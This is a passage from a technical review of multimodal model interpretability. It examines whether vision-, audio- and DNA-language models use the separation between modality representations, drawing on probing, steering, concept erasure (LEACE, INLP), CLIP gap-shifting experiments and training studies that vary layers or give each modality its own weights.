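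The results also show that separability can't be used to find the layer where content passes between image and text. Chameleon's clusters are equally pure before and after layer 10, and a modality probe would almost certainly score close to 100% at every layer.

The corresponding claim about alignment still holds. In Chameleon, image and text tokens share few clusters and few directions, so the modalities are both separate and poorly aligned.

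## Changing or erasing the modality signal to see whether the model uses it

A linear probe can recover information from a hidden state even if the model never uses it. To test whether models depend on the difference between image and text tokens, researchers have altered or partly removed that difference and checked how this affected the models' answers.

### Mismatched images and captions

Hua and colleagues, who also ran the layer-0 probe, gave 11 vision-language models a photograph with a caption that described a different scene, then asked what was in either the image or the caption. To answer correctly, a model has to keep track of which input each piece of information came from.

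The captions came from Flickr30k and MSCOCO. The researchers used only captions that scored below 0.2 for similarity to every true caption of the photograph. In a human check of 20 such pairs, none matched. All models except InstructBLIP were given the image and caption in both orders. GPT-5.4-mini classified each answer as reflecting the image, the caption or neither, and its labels matched those of human judges on 88 of 100 answers.

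The researchers scored each model by its selectivity, which is unrelated to the probe selectivity of Hewitt and Liang. If $n_r$ answers reflect the requested source and $n_o$ reflect the other one, then

$$S = \frac{n_r - n_o}{n_r + n_o}.$$

The score ranges from −1, when the model always reports the wrong source, to 1, when it always reports the requested source. A score of 0.6 means that 80% of the valid answers came from the requested source.

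Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored close to 1, and InstructBLIP-7B scored below 0. Models with marker tokens around the image generally did better than models without them. The models with markers are also newer, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the markers.

To test whether models identify modality from markers in the prompt or from the tokens themselves, Hua and colleagues edited the prompts given to Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and InternVL3-14B. They either deleted the image markers and the word "Caption:" or swapped them, so that "Caption:" came before the image. If models relied only on markers, deleting them should bring selectivity to about 0 and swapping them should reverse the answers. If models relied only on the tokens themselves, neither change should matter. Selectivity fell in both cases but stayed above zero, so the models seem to use both cues.

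Accuracy differed widely between the two questions, which the average does not show. Models still answered questions about the image well, but their accuracy on questions about the caption fell to about chance, and InternVL3's fell below it. A model can recognize an image without a marker, but an unlabeled caption is just more text in the prompt. The scoring may also exaggerate the drop. If nothing in the prompt is labeled "caption," describing the photograph is a reasonable answer to "What is in the caption?", and after the swap it is arguably the correct one.

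The choice of word mattered a lot. When the label and the question used "text" instead of "caption," deleting or swapping the markers had little effect in Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma-3, and a somewhat larger one in InternVL3. With "document," the models again depended heavily on the markers. The sentence about the scene was the same kind of input in all three cases, and a modality probe would have classified its tokens as text each time. But "text" describes what those tokens are, while "caption" and "document" describe a role that only a label can assign. So models can apparently connect the words "image" and "text" to the right tokens using differences between the tokens themselves, which is the kind of information a modality probe detects.

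### Markers change the tokens that follow them

The markers also affect the hidden states of the content around them. Hua and colleagues ran each model on a normal prompt and saved the hidden states at the image and caption positions. They then ran it without the markers and inserted the saved states at those positions. The model could no longer attend to the markers, so any improvement had to come from marker information already in the saved states.

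In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, selectivity on caption questions rose from about 0 to about 0.6, so the share of valid answers that were correct rose from about half to about four-fifths. The effect was weaker in InternVL3. Selectivity on image questions rose less, but it had less room to rise. Under a causal mask, only a marker that comes before the content can have this effect, so an end-of-image token can't label the image tokens this way.

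### Vectors that make a model report the wrong source

In another experiment, Hua and colleagues added one learned vector to the image part of the prompt and another to the caption part, at a single layer, without changing the model's weights. They placed the vectors either on the marker tokens or on the content tokens. They trained the vectors on 4,000 MSCOCO examples so that a question about the image would produce the model's usual answer about the caption, and vice versa.

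On 100 new examples, vectors on the markers pushed the selectivity of Qwen2.5-VL-32B close to −1 across a broad range of early and middle layers, meaning the model almost always reported the wrong source. Swapping the markers had never achieved this. Vectors on the content tokens also pushed selectivity below zero, but less strongly. Both kinds became weaker in later layers. In Gemma-3-12B they had lost their effect by the middle of the network, while in InternVL3-14B they worked over a wider range. The vectors may weaken in later layers because the relevant information has already reached the question's positions by then. That would agree with the attention knockout experiments, in which blocking image content mattered mostly in early and middle layers.

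Training rewarded these vectors only for producing the wrong answer, so they may work by changing how the model interprets the question rather than by changing a token's apparent modality. In Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, a vector on the first or last token of the prompt also caused many errors, especially in early layers, although vectors on the markers were more effective. The interventions also disrupted the models' language. Asked about a photograph of pizzas, Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered "people walking the at market," a garbled version of the caption.

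Hua and colleagues describe the experiment as a search for the positions where intervention works best. They don't claim to have isolated a single clean direction for modality, which they consider difficult partly because an image covers hundreds of tokens. They trained their modality probe only at layer 0, so it is unknown whether a probe would label the altered tokens differently.

### How to erase a direction

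Concept erasure is a more direct way to test whether a model uses modality identity, because it removes the information that a linear probe relies on. The simplest version deletes one direction. If $v$ is a vector of length one, replace each hidden state $h$ with

$$h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v.$$

Every token now has $v\cdot h' = 0$, and its components in all perpendicular directions are unchanged.

**Mean projection** takes $v$ along $\delta = \mu_I - \mu_T$, the difference between the average image state and the average text state. Deleting this direction makes the two averages equal. The earlier gradient argument showed that a logistic probe can then do no better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves this for linear probes with any convex loss, because by Jensen's inequality, replacing each token with the average of its modality can't increase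 a linear predictor's loss. The paper also proves the converse, that some linear probe can beat a constant guess if the averages differ.

This guarantee covers probes trained with a convex loss, but not every threshold. Suppose 90% of image tokens have the value −1 along some direction and 10% have the value 9, while text tokens have the same values with opposite signs. Both averages are zero, so a logistic probe learns nothing, yet a threshold at zero classifies 90% of the tokens correctly. This could matter in models where a few tokens have extremely long vectors.

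**Iterative nullspace projection** (INLP) trains a linear classifier, deletes the direction it used, and repeats until new classifiers fail. It often needs many rounds because the best classifier doesn't usually point along $\delta$, the difference between the averages. If the coordinates are correlated and have covariance $\Sigma$, it points along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Deleting that direction leaves part of $\delta$ for the next classifier to find, and each round also removes useful information.

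**LEACE** (least-squares concept erasure) also makes the averages equal, but it changes the hidden states as little as possible. For two classes with overall average $\mu$ and an invertible overall covariance $\Sigma$, the general formula from Belrose and colleagues reduces to

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta.$$

The fraction differs by 1 between the average image token and the average text token, so subtracting the fraction times $\delta$ from each token makes the two averages equal. Mean projection sets the coordinate along $\delta$ to zero, while LEACE replaces it with the best linear prediction from the other coordinates. If that coordinate also helped to encode color, LEACE keeps the color information that the other coordinates can reproduce.

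The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, erased grammatical information from BERT and measured how well it could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. The table gives their results for detailed part-of-speech tags. Accuracy without any removal was 94.1%.

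| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasing tags | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

INLP caused the largest drop in accuracy, but random removal caused an even larger one, so the drop cannot be attributed to part of speech. The same happened with syntactic dependencies, though not with a coarser set of tags. BERT's hidden states have only 768 dimensions, and INLP had damaged most of them. With mean projection and LEACE, random removal did almost no harm, so the loss of accuracy can be attributed to the tags. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the correct tags back to the altered models, accuracy recovered to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE and to 92% after INLP, which suggests that INLP had also removed other information.

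A fair control for erasing modality should change the hidden states by about as much as the erasure does. Removing the same number of random directions isn't enough because, based on the cosine similarities at layer 0, the difference between image and text accounts for roughly 11% of the total variance, while a random direction in 4,096 dimensions accounts for about 0.02%.

### Erased information can come back

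Erasing information at one layer doesn't keep it out of later layers. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, showed this in AION-1, a transformer that combines images of galaxies with measurements of their brightness. They used LEACE to erase information about how spread out a galaxy is from the first block's output. A linear probe's $R^2$ for this property, the share of variation it could predict, fell from 0.903 to 0. After attention in the second block, it returned to 0.909, close to the unmodified model's 0.912.

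The erasure still lowered the $R^2$ of a probe for the galaxy's redshift, which indicates its distance, by 0.054 at the end of the encoder, compared with 0.011 for a control eraser trained on shuffled labels. The rebuilt signal did not fully replace the original. The eraser removed spatial extent only from the average over token positions, so the individual tokens may have kept enough detail for the model to reconstruct it.

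Spatial extent is a content property, but modality could return in a similar way. Suppose that, after erasure, text tokens have the value 0 along some direction and image tokens have the values 1 and −1 equally often. The averages are equal, so a logistic probe fails. An MLP can compute the absolute value, which is 1 for every image token and 0 for every text token, so a linear probe can recover modality again. Attention to a nearby marker could also restore a token's modality signal.

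Belrose and colleagues use concept scrubbing, which erases a concept at every layer. They fit an eraser at the first layer, run the next layer on the altered states, fit a new eraser there, and continue through the last layer. Erasers fitted independently on the original model may fail, because each edit changes what the later layers receive.

Concept scrubbing has been used to remove part-of-speech information from text-only models. In LLaMA-7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions had no visible effect. An older erasure method, which preserves less of the other information, raised the loss to 3.24, so using it alone would have greatly exaggerated how much the model depends on part of speech.

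Nobody seems to have erased modality identity from a vision-language model while it answers questions about images. Erasing it should make the answers worse if attention heads use the modality offset to find the image, but should leave them unchanged if the heads use only the content, as in the toy model of a fully fused network. The experiment would test whether the model needs modality identity, but it would not show the layer where image content moves into the text.

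### Language identity: easy to steer, hard to remove

The language of a text is a useful comparison with modality because it is also easy to read from hidden states and separate from content. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) looked for a direction that separated two languages in seven text-generating models. At each layer, Srivastav used principal component analysis and chose the component along which the languages differed most relative to their spread.

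Adding a multiple of this direction to the hidden states reliably changed the output language. In the 24-layer Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from English toward Chinese at layer 18 produced text that was 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. Steering from Chinese toward English reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while the random vector reduced it only to 86.6%.

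Removing the language direction often made little difference. For each layer, Srivastav set the coordinate along this direction to its average over both languages and let the model continue. Output that was normally Chinese stayed mostly Chinese after removal in the early and middle layers, but removal in the last layer reduced the share of Chinese characters to 17.6%.

A direction can control an output even if the model doesn't need that direction to produce it. Steering pushes the hidden state far toward one language, while removal takes away only one of perhaps several signals. Later layers may also restore the signal from other tokens in the prompt. This can't happen after the last layer, which may explain why removal had such a large effect there. Srivastav likewise concludes that the direction is useful for control but is probably only part of how the models represent language.

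Steering can also fail by being too strong. On 200 science questions, moderate steering made the model reason in Chinese 98% of the time and lowered accuracy from 92% to 80.5%. Strong steering produced Chinese every time but no valid answers. Hua and colleagues' learned vectors similarly changed which source a model reported but made its output less fluent. Successfully steering modality would therefore not show that the model normally depends on the direction used.

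### An image-text direction in text-only reasoning

Zhang and colleagues, in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking*, did remove a direction based on the difference between modalities, but only while models worked on text. They wanted to know whether training on images changes how a model reasons about space when there is no image. They took $v$ along the difference between the average text and image representations, and changed the hidden states in selected layers to

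$$h' = h-\alpha\,(v\cdot h)\,v.$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ deletes the direction completely. Six of the ten model configurations used full removal, and the other four used a strength chosen in preliminary tests.

Most comparisons used two tasks with 250 questions each. The navigation task asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, and the logic task asks whether an expression made of words like "True," "and" and "not" is true. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the table instead reports results on questions about colored objects and a puzzle about who is telling the truth. All changes are in percentage points.

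| Model | Change on spatial task | Change on control task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | −27.6 | +5.6 | 33.2 |
| Liquid | −12.8 | +8.8 | 21.6 |
| Emu3 | −41.6 | −20.8 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −28.6 | About +1 | 30.0 |

The effect depends on which direction is removed. In Chameleon-7B, removing any one of 101 random directions did not match the effect of removing $v$. A stricter control removed directions that held as much of the hidden states' squared length as $v$ did. Removing these produced an average difference of −1.9 points between the tasks, compared with 15.2 for $v$ in the same test. Partly restoring the removed component one layer later recovered 8 of the 27.6 points lost on navigation.

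Chameleon-30B was at first an exception. Zhang and colleagues removed the direction calculated from its vocabulary in 19 combinations of layers and strengths, without the expected effect. They then recalculated the direction by passing real images through the model together with text. Removing this new direction from a middle block of layers reduced navigation accuracy from 57.6% to 24.0% but left logic accuracy almost unchanged (55.6% to 55.2%). The old and new directions were nearly orthogonal. An erasure experiment can therefore fail simply because the researchers chose the wrong direction, even if they calculated it from a real difference between image and text vectors.

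The contrast between decodability and use is clearer in BAGEL, which has separate routes for interpreting and generating images. A probe restricted to the image-text direction of the interpretation route recovered spatial information with 73% accuracy, but removing that direction did not selectively harm spatial reasoning. Removing the generation route's direction reduced performance on spatial reasoning by 16.8 points more than on the control tasks, but at that strength it also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, by 53.6 points.

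The experiments may not measure spatial reasoning. Guessing on the yes-or-no navigation questions should give about 50% accuracy, but after the removal Chameleon-7B fell from about 41% to about 14%, and Emu3 fell from 41.6% to zero. A model that had only lost its ability to reason about space should still get some answers right by luck. Perhaps these models stopped giving usable answers, or nearly always chose the wrong one. Navigation accuracy rose by 39.3 points in Qwen3-VL-32B and barely changed in Qwen3-VL-8B, so the main evidence for the Qwen models comes from the colored-objects task.

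The claim that image training introduced the effect in Chameleon is also weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues removed Chameleon's direction from the text-only LLaMA-7B and found only a 2-point drop in navigation accuracy. But Chameleon was trained from scratch, so a direction in its hidden space has no particular meaning in LLaMA's. The test is more informative for Qwen2.5-VL, which is built on the text-only Qwen2.5. Removing Qwen2.5-VL's direction from Qwen2.5-7B produced a difference of 18.5 points between the tasks. The direction already mattered in a model without image training, so it can't serve only to distinguish images from text.

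Even if the spatial effect is real, it doesn't show that models use modality identity. Every token in these prompts was text, so modality couldn't have helped the model distinguish one token from another. Removing the direction also removes any constant offset the tokens share along it. In the relevant layers of BAGEL's generation route, this direction accounted for 47–58% of the hidden states' squared length, but only 0.4–3.2% after subtracting the average state, so the intervention there mostly shifted every token by the same vector. LEACE and the language study avoid such a shift by measuring from the average.

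### Removing most of the variation in audio tokens

In *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, Billa (2026) found that deleting much of what distinguishes audio or image tokens from text can slightly improve a model's predictions. The study covers two speech models and three image models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Probes showed that these models carry a lot of nontext information to their last layer. In Qwen2-Audio, a probe could identify which of 40 people was speaking with 96.1% accuracy after the adapter and 58.9% after the last layer, compared with 2.5% for guessing. In Prismatic-D, an image model with a DINOv2 encoder, a probe could identify which of 69 object categories an image showed with 79.2% accuracy at both points.

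To see whether the models used what was specific to audio or images, Billa found the directions in which the adapter's output varied most. For each direction $u_k$, the study compared the variance of text representations with the variance $\lambda_k$ of the adapter's output:

$$\rho_k = \frac{u_k^\top \Sigma_T\, u_k}{\lambda_k}.$$

Billa counted a direction as modality-specific if $\rho_k$ was below 0.5, meaning that text varied less than half as much along it. Billa then deleted these directions from the adapter's output and measured the change in loss on 200 samples per model, where a negative change is an improvement.

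| Model | Directions removed | Share of variance | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 5 modality-specific | 97.6% | −0.1% |
| | 5 text-aligned | 1.8% | +1.0% |
| | 5 random | 0.1% | +0.2% |
| Prismatic-D | 53 modality-specific | 71.0% | −11.1% |
| | 47 text-aligned | 29.0% | −0.07% |
| | 53 random | 39.1% | −5.1% |

In Qwen2-Audio, five directions held nearly all of the variance, but the model predicted text slightly better without them. Billa explains this with the concept of a mismatched decoder from communication theory, which is designed for one source but used on another. A language model trained mainly on text can use differences it learned from text, while unfamiliar variation acts as noise.

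The paper also proves an upper limit on how much usable information a model can lose because audio or image states differ from text states. The limit grows with the distance between the two distributions and with how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in its input. For the speech models, the limit is too loose to be informative, so Billa uses the product of distance and sensitivity only to rank models. The ranking doesn't match the measured drops in speaker accuracy very well. The largest drop, 39%, was in Qwen2-Audio, whose product is 19. Ultravox, the other speech model, has a product of 162, but its drop was between 8% and 30%.

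A training experiment on Ultravox supports the more general idea that a model can encode information without using it. A probe could identify a speaker's emotion with 55.7% accuracy, but the model answered correctly only 17.3% of the time, close to chance for six emotions. After a small amount of training on emotion questions, the model's accuracy rose to 61.8%, while the probe's rose only to 63.2%. A linear classifier could already read most of the information before training, and training mainly taught the model to use it in its answers.

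The deletion results are less conclusive. In Prismatic-D, removing random directions also improved the loss, by almost as much per unit of variance removed. The comparison doesn't include a run with no audio or image, so it is unclear how much the loss depended on these inputs. Normalization could also contribute. In Qwen2-Audio, deleting a few very large components can make the remaining ones up to about six times larger after normalization, so the loss might fall because the useful directions are amplified rather than because noise is removed.

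### Why removal can hurt in one study and help in another

Zhang and colleagues found that deleting an image-text direction makes some answers worse, while Billa found that deleting modality-specific directions can improve predictions. Both can be right because they deleted different things. To see how, add one term to the toy model of a fully fused network, with audio in place of images:

$$h_{\text{audio}} = c + \tfrac12 m + s\,u, \qquad h_{\text{text}} = c - \tfrac12 m.$$

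In the new term, $s$ is a number that varies widely across audio tokens, perhaps with loudness. We assume that $u$ is orthogonal to the content $c$ and the modality offset $m$, and that $s$ averages zero.

Zhang and colleagues would delete $m$, the direction of the difference between the averages, whereas Billa would delete $u$, because audio varies along it and text doesn't. The offset $m$ is the same for every audio token, so it contributes nothing to the variance within audio. Deleting $u$ could remove 97.6% of that variance and still leave a modality probe at 100% accuracy. A logistic probe would fail if $m$ were deleted, but all of the variation in $s$ would remain.

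The tests also measured different abilities. Zhang and colleagues changed hidden states inside the network during text-only reasoning, whereas Billa changed the adapter's output while models processed audio or images. The probes for speakers and objects describe the unmodified models, and a model can carry a speaker's identity to the last layer even if predicting the words doesn't require it, so the probe results don't conflict with a lower loss after deletion.

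In real models, $u$ and $m$ may overlap, so deleting one could remove part of the other. But a direction can still be "modality-specific" in Billa's sense without helping a probe identify modality. The lower loss in Qwen2-Audio therefore doesn't show that the model works better when audio and text tokens are harder to tell apart.

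## Training experiments that change the separation or the place of fusion

If the early separation between image and text hindered fusion, models trained to have less separation should work better. Some researchers have tested this by shrinking or widening the gap between the modalities. Others have changed which layers or tokens combine the modalities, or have built the separation into the model by giving each modality its own weights.

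### Moving the two clouds in CLIP

Liang and colleagues ran the first experiments on CLIP. They computed the vector $\Delta$, of length 0.82, from the average caption embedding to the average image embedding. They then moved every image embedding $x$ to $x-\lambda\Delta$ and every caption embedding $y$ to $y+\lambda\Delta$, and rescaled the results to length one. Small positive values of $\lambda$ narrow the gap between image and caption embeddings, and negative values widen it.

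The table shows the accuracy of CLIP on five classification tasks with the original gap and with the best gap they found.

| Task | Original gap | Best gap | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 90.13% | 90.81% | Wider |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 66.58% | 67.37% | Narrower |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 54.10% | 56.45% | Narrower |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.89% | 53.96% | Wider |
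| Hateful Memes | 58.00% | 58.11% | Wider |

If the original setting is one of the many tested, the best result can't be worse than the original, so gains of less than one point are weak evidence. The direction of the best shift also varies between tasks.

It is doubtful that these shifts test how well images and text work together. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a text embedding $y_k$ for each class $k$. Before rescaling, the shifted score is

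$$(x-\lambda\Delta)\cdot(y_k+\lambda\Delta) = x\cdot y_k-\lambda\,\Delta\cdot y_k+\text{a term that is the same for every class}.$$

Rescaling divides this by a length that depends on the class only through $\Delta\cdot y_k$. If every class name had the same component along $\Delta$, no prediction would change, however far the clouds moved. The shift therefore changes predictions by making some class names easier to predict than others.

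The same mechanism could explain why widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 made CLIP less likely to give photographs of faces a crime-related or nonhuman label in all seven racial groups tested. The share of faces given such labels fell from 15.7% to 13.7% for white faces and from 6.3% to 5.2% for Middle Eastern faces, while ordinary accuracy fell by 0.08 percentage points. Widening the gap too far produced more nonhuman labels, and narrowing it too far produced more crime-related ones.

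Changing the temperature in CLIP's loss can also change the gap, even when the data stays the same. The loss divides similarities by this temperature, which reached 1/100 during CLIP's training. At that temperature, the loss was lowest when the gap was at its original distance of 0.82. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP at a temperature of 1/10 or 1, the gap shrank greatly or closed.

### Gap size and performance in 98 models

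Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 models of this type and found that those with larger gaps performed slightly better. But larger models also performed better. Among models trained on large datasets, the rank correlation between model size and performance was 0.58 for finding captions and 0.62 for ImageNet classification. After controlling for such factors, they found that a smaller gap was associated with better performance and concluded that the gap is worth reducing.

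Reducing the separation between images and captions in an already trained model didn't improve performance in one experiment. The dimensions that differed most between the two were set to zero, one after another. Performance fell sharply at first, then partly recovered as the separation shrank. These dimensions had large values, so removing them and rescaling the rest changed which images and captions were most similar.

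Dhimoïla and colleagues closed the gap more selectively, by removing learned directions that were active for only one modality. Their measure of retrieval performance changed by about 0.02 or less in five of the six models, but fell by 0.125 in the smaller of the two CLIP models.

Moving all of a modality's embeddings together also can't repair differences in how each modality arranges its content, because adding one constant vector to all the image embeddings leaves the distances between them unchanged. Schrodi and colleagues ranked each class's neighbors by similarity, once using images and once using text, and measured the share of neighbor pairs whose order differed. In nine of ten comparisons, the share was within 0.01 of 0.5, the value expected for unrelated rankings. That is surprisingly poor agreement for models that match images with class names, so the measure may be too strict.

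Retraining gave clearer improvements. Schrodi and colleagues trained CLIP models on the same images with full captions, half of each caption or a quarter. Fuller captions produced a smaller gap, and the model trained on full captions retrieved matches better than the one trained on half captions. But fuller captions also teach a model more about each image, so the better data may have caused both the smaller gap and the better retrieval.

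In another experiment, they fine-tuned the full-caption model on quarter captions, which leave more doubt about which caption belongs to an image, once with an adjustable temperature and once with a fixed one. The predictions were similarly uncertain in both runs, but the gap grew more when the temperature was fixed. This suggests that the gap can help the model's predictions reflect uncertainty. The temperature is the same for all inputs, but changes to the embeddings can adjust uncertainty separately for each image.

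### A shared vocabulary and the claim of zero gap

*Mind the Gap No More* proposes avoiding the gap from the start. Its method, One Tokenizer, adds codes for the second modality to a language model's vocabulary instead of using a separate encoder. The paper claims to prove that such a model has no gap at any layer.

It defines the gap as the distance between the two modalities' averages, divided by the typical spread within a modality. The proof assumes that the embeddings of both vocabularies are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution. The averages of $|V_A|$ and $|V_B|$ such vectors in $d$ dimensions then differ only by chance, and the gap at layer 0 is about

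$$\sqrt{d\left(\frac{1}{|V_A|}+\frac{1}{|V_B|}\right)},$$

which approaches zero as both vocabularies grow. This part is correct, but it describes embeddings before any training. The paper's experiments extend Qwen3-1.7B, whose word embeddings come from earlier training, so the assumption holds only if the new embeddings are drawn to match them.

The second step extends the result to every later layer by assuming that each layer is Lipschitz continuous, meaning it can multiply the distance between two inputs by at most some factor $B$. The gap after $l$ layers would be at most $B^l$ times the initial gap. With $B=2$ and Qwen3-1.7B's 28 layers, that factor is about 268 million, so the bound is useless unless the initial gap is exactly zero.

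The proof's larger error is to treat the average of a layer's outputs as the layer's output for the average input. The two differ when the layer is nonlinear, which is also why an MLP could restore a modality signal after concept erasure made the modalities' averages equal. The proof that encoder-based models always keep a gap is flawed too, because a layer can keep every pair of tokens apart and still bring the two modalities' averages together.

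A weaker version of the theorem still holds. Under the paper's assumption, the two vocabularies initially have the same distribution, not just the same average, so applying any fixed function to each token separately keeps their distributions the same. But attention combines each token with its context, which differs between modalities, and training gives the tokens different meanings.

Trained models don't fit the claim either. Serra and colleagues found that Chameleon and Emu3, which the paper cites as examples of a shared vocabulary, both keep images and text in separate clusters at every layer.

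A logistic probe would fail if the averages were exactly equal, but some threshold rules could still work. A nearly zero gap guarantees even less, because the paper divides the distance between the averages by the typical spread rather than the spread along the line between them. If the averages are 0.1 apart and the typical spread is 1, a linear probe is still almost perfect when tokens vary by only 0.01 along that line. The paper also measures the gap using only the first two principal components, while a probe can use every dimension.

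### What the DNA experiments show

*Mind the Gap No More* tested One Tokenizer on DNA and text to avoid the noise that comes from turning pictures into codes. One Tokenizer correctly answered 99.3% of a set of questions about genetic variants and disease, compared with 88.4% for the best encoder-based model. On 18 DNA classification tasks, it averaged 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.54–0.56 for the other models, and it came first on 10 of the tasks. Its gap at layer 0 was much smaller than theirs, though not zero.

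It's hard to attribute these results to the gap because the researchers trained all of One Tokenizer's weights but used LoRA for the baseline they had designed to align DNA with text. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them.

Two of the paper's other experiments suggest that the gap does not determine accuracy. In the first, accuracy on the disease questions was 86.8% when the DNA embeddings stayed at their starting values, 97.9% when only the text embeddings stayed fixed, and 99.3% when both changed. The proof describes the starting values, so keeping the DNA embeddings there should have helped if a zero gap improved accuracy.

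The second experiment varied the number of DNA letters per token. The table adds the starting gap that the paper's formula predicts from Qwen3-1.7B's 2,048 dimensions and 150,000 text tokens.

| Letters per token | DNA tokens | Predicted starting gap | Classification score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20.2 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 25 | 9.1 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 125 | 4.0 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 625 | 1.8 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 0.4 | 0.62 |
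| 7 | 78,125 | 0.2 | 0.53 |

As token length increases from two to six letters, the predicted gap shrinks by a factor of more than 20, but the score hardly changes. The score is lowest where the gap is smallest. These results don't support the idea that a large starting gap limits performance, though they don't isolate the effect of the gap, because longer tokens also make sequences shorter and individual tokens rarer.

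### Training only the middle layers

Another way to test the role of early layers is to leave them unchanged during multimodal training. Palacios and colleagues did this with LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B. In one run they trained only the middle layers of the language model, and in another only the remaining layers. They also trained the adapter in every run, and OneVision's vision encoder in every OneVision run. The table gives scores as percentages of a fully trained model's scores, averaged over all 20 benchmarks or over those in each category.

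| Layers trained | Multiple choice | Open questions | Compositional tasks | Captions | Overall | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 6–16 | 98.2 | 100.2 | 101.1 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 86.1 |
| LLaVA, all others | 92.5 | 95.0 | 95.1 | 97.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| OneVision, 8–25 | 101.2 | 99.1 | 100.3 | 98.3 | 100.4 | 75.7 |
| OneVision, all others | 98.5 | 95.0 | 100.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 79.0 |

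The number of trained layers doesn't explain the middle layers' advantage, since in LLaVA the middle run trained 11 layers and the other run trained 21, plus the word embeddings and the output layer. When Palacios and colleagues compared blocks of eight consecutive layers, the best blocks were in the early-to-middle part of both networks and overlapped substantially with the chosen ranges. The middle layers' advantage was also larger on benchmarks that depend more on the image, with a rank correlation of about 0.5.

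LLaVA learned to use images almost as well as usual with its first six layers unchanged. This is evidence against the idea that those layers have to learn to merge the modalities before fusion can work. But the adapter could still change what entered those layers, and Palacios and colleagues didn't measure whether a modality probe's accuracy changed.

With the middle layers frozen, LLaVA still reached 93.7% of full performance and OneVision reached 98.0%, so the results don't show that these layers must adapt. Knockout experiments indicate that much of the transfer happens in the middle layers, but layers trained on text can apparently perform much of this transfer without further training. The main comparison also has no run with the whole language model frozen, which would show how much performance improves from training any of its layers.

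Palacios and colleagues chose the middle layers from intervention and content-probing results, then checked the choice by comparing matching photographs and captions. They gave each model questions with a photograph and the same questions with a caption in its place. For each question, they found its nearest neighbor among the photograph versions and checked how close the caption versions of those two questions were to each other. Multimodal training improved this match by at least 85% in layers 6–16 of LLaVA and 9–25 of OneVision, nearly the same ranges they had chosen.

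### Spreading transfer over many image tokens

In Chameleon and Emu3, image content reaches the text mainly through the end-of-image token. Serra and colleagues tested whether training could change this route. They fine-tuned both models for one pass over 15,000 examples, or about 117 updates, while blocking the text's access to that token.

By the end of training, the models performed almost as well without the token as with it. Models trained on the same examples without the block still depended on the token. Image content can therefore reach the text by other routes, and brief training is enough to establish them.

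Performance with every token available stayed about the same throughout training. The single-token route apparently wasn't limiting performance on these tasks, and the main benefit of a wider route was robustness to losing one token. Serra and colleagues report the models' performance after this training but not their clusters, so it is unclear whether images and text also became less separate.

### Separate weights for each modality

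Some designers keep the modalities apart deliberately. A common approach is to share attention but give each modality its own MLP. Using the notation from the start of the report, the update at position $i$ becomes

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = h_i^{(l)}+a_i+\mathrm{MLP}_{m_i}\big(h_i^{(l)}+a_i\big),$$

where $m_i$ is the modality of the token at that position. The model's software uses this label to select the weights. Different weights produce different average updates for images and text, so this design tends to maintain or increase their separation. Attention can still move content between them.

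Mixture-of-Transformers and Mono-InternVL, both from 2024, use separate feed-forward weights for each modality. Mixture-of-Transformers also separates the attention projections and normalization weights, while Mono-InternVL adds visual MLPs to an existing language model.

*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) compared shared and separate MLPs in models trained on about a trillion tokens, half of them text and half multimodal. Separate MLPs improved text prediction, image generation and image understanding. Each token still passed through only one MLP, so computation was the same, but the model had more weights in total, which alone could explain some of the improvement.

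*PAN 2* (2026) compared a video-generation model that had separate weights for video and text with three shared-weight models of similar total size, about 3 billion parameters. At equal training compute, the model with separate weights had a loss of 0.3834, compared with 0.3868 for both a wider and a deeper shared model and 0.3920 for a shared model with larger MLPs. Separate weights therefore lowered the loss by only about 1% to 2%, but each training step was 1.16 to 1.29 times faster than in the wider shared model.

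Image and language processing can be partly separated, but the two modalities still need to exchange information. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) found that sharing all weights made images and language compete for capacity and worsened performance on both. Giving each modality its own MLPs reduced this competition while preserving the benefits of shared attention.

*MOSAIC* (2026) divides the residual stream into a part for each modality and connects the parts with cross-attention layers. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.657. The score fell to 0.576 when ordinary attention replaced the modality-specific attention, and to 0.587 when standard layers replaced the cross-attention layers. Both keeping the modalities apart and letting them exchange information therefore improved the score.

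In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) found that mixture-of-experts models worked consistently better with learned routing than with experts assigned by modality. In these models, each layer has several MLPs, and a router chooses which ones process each token. The learned experts still specialized in images or text, especially in the first and last layers.

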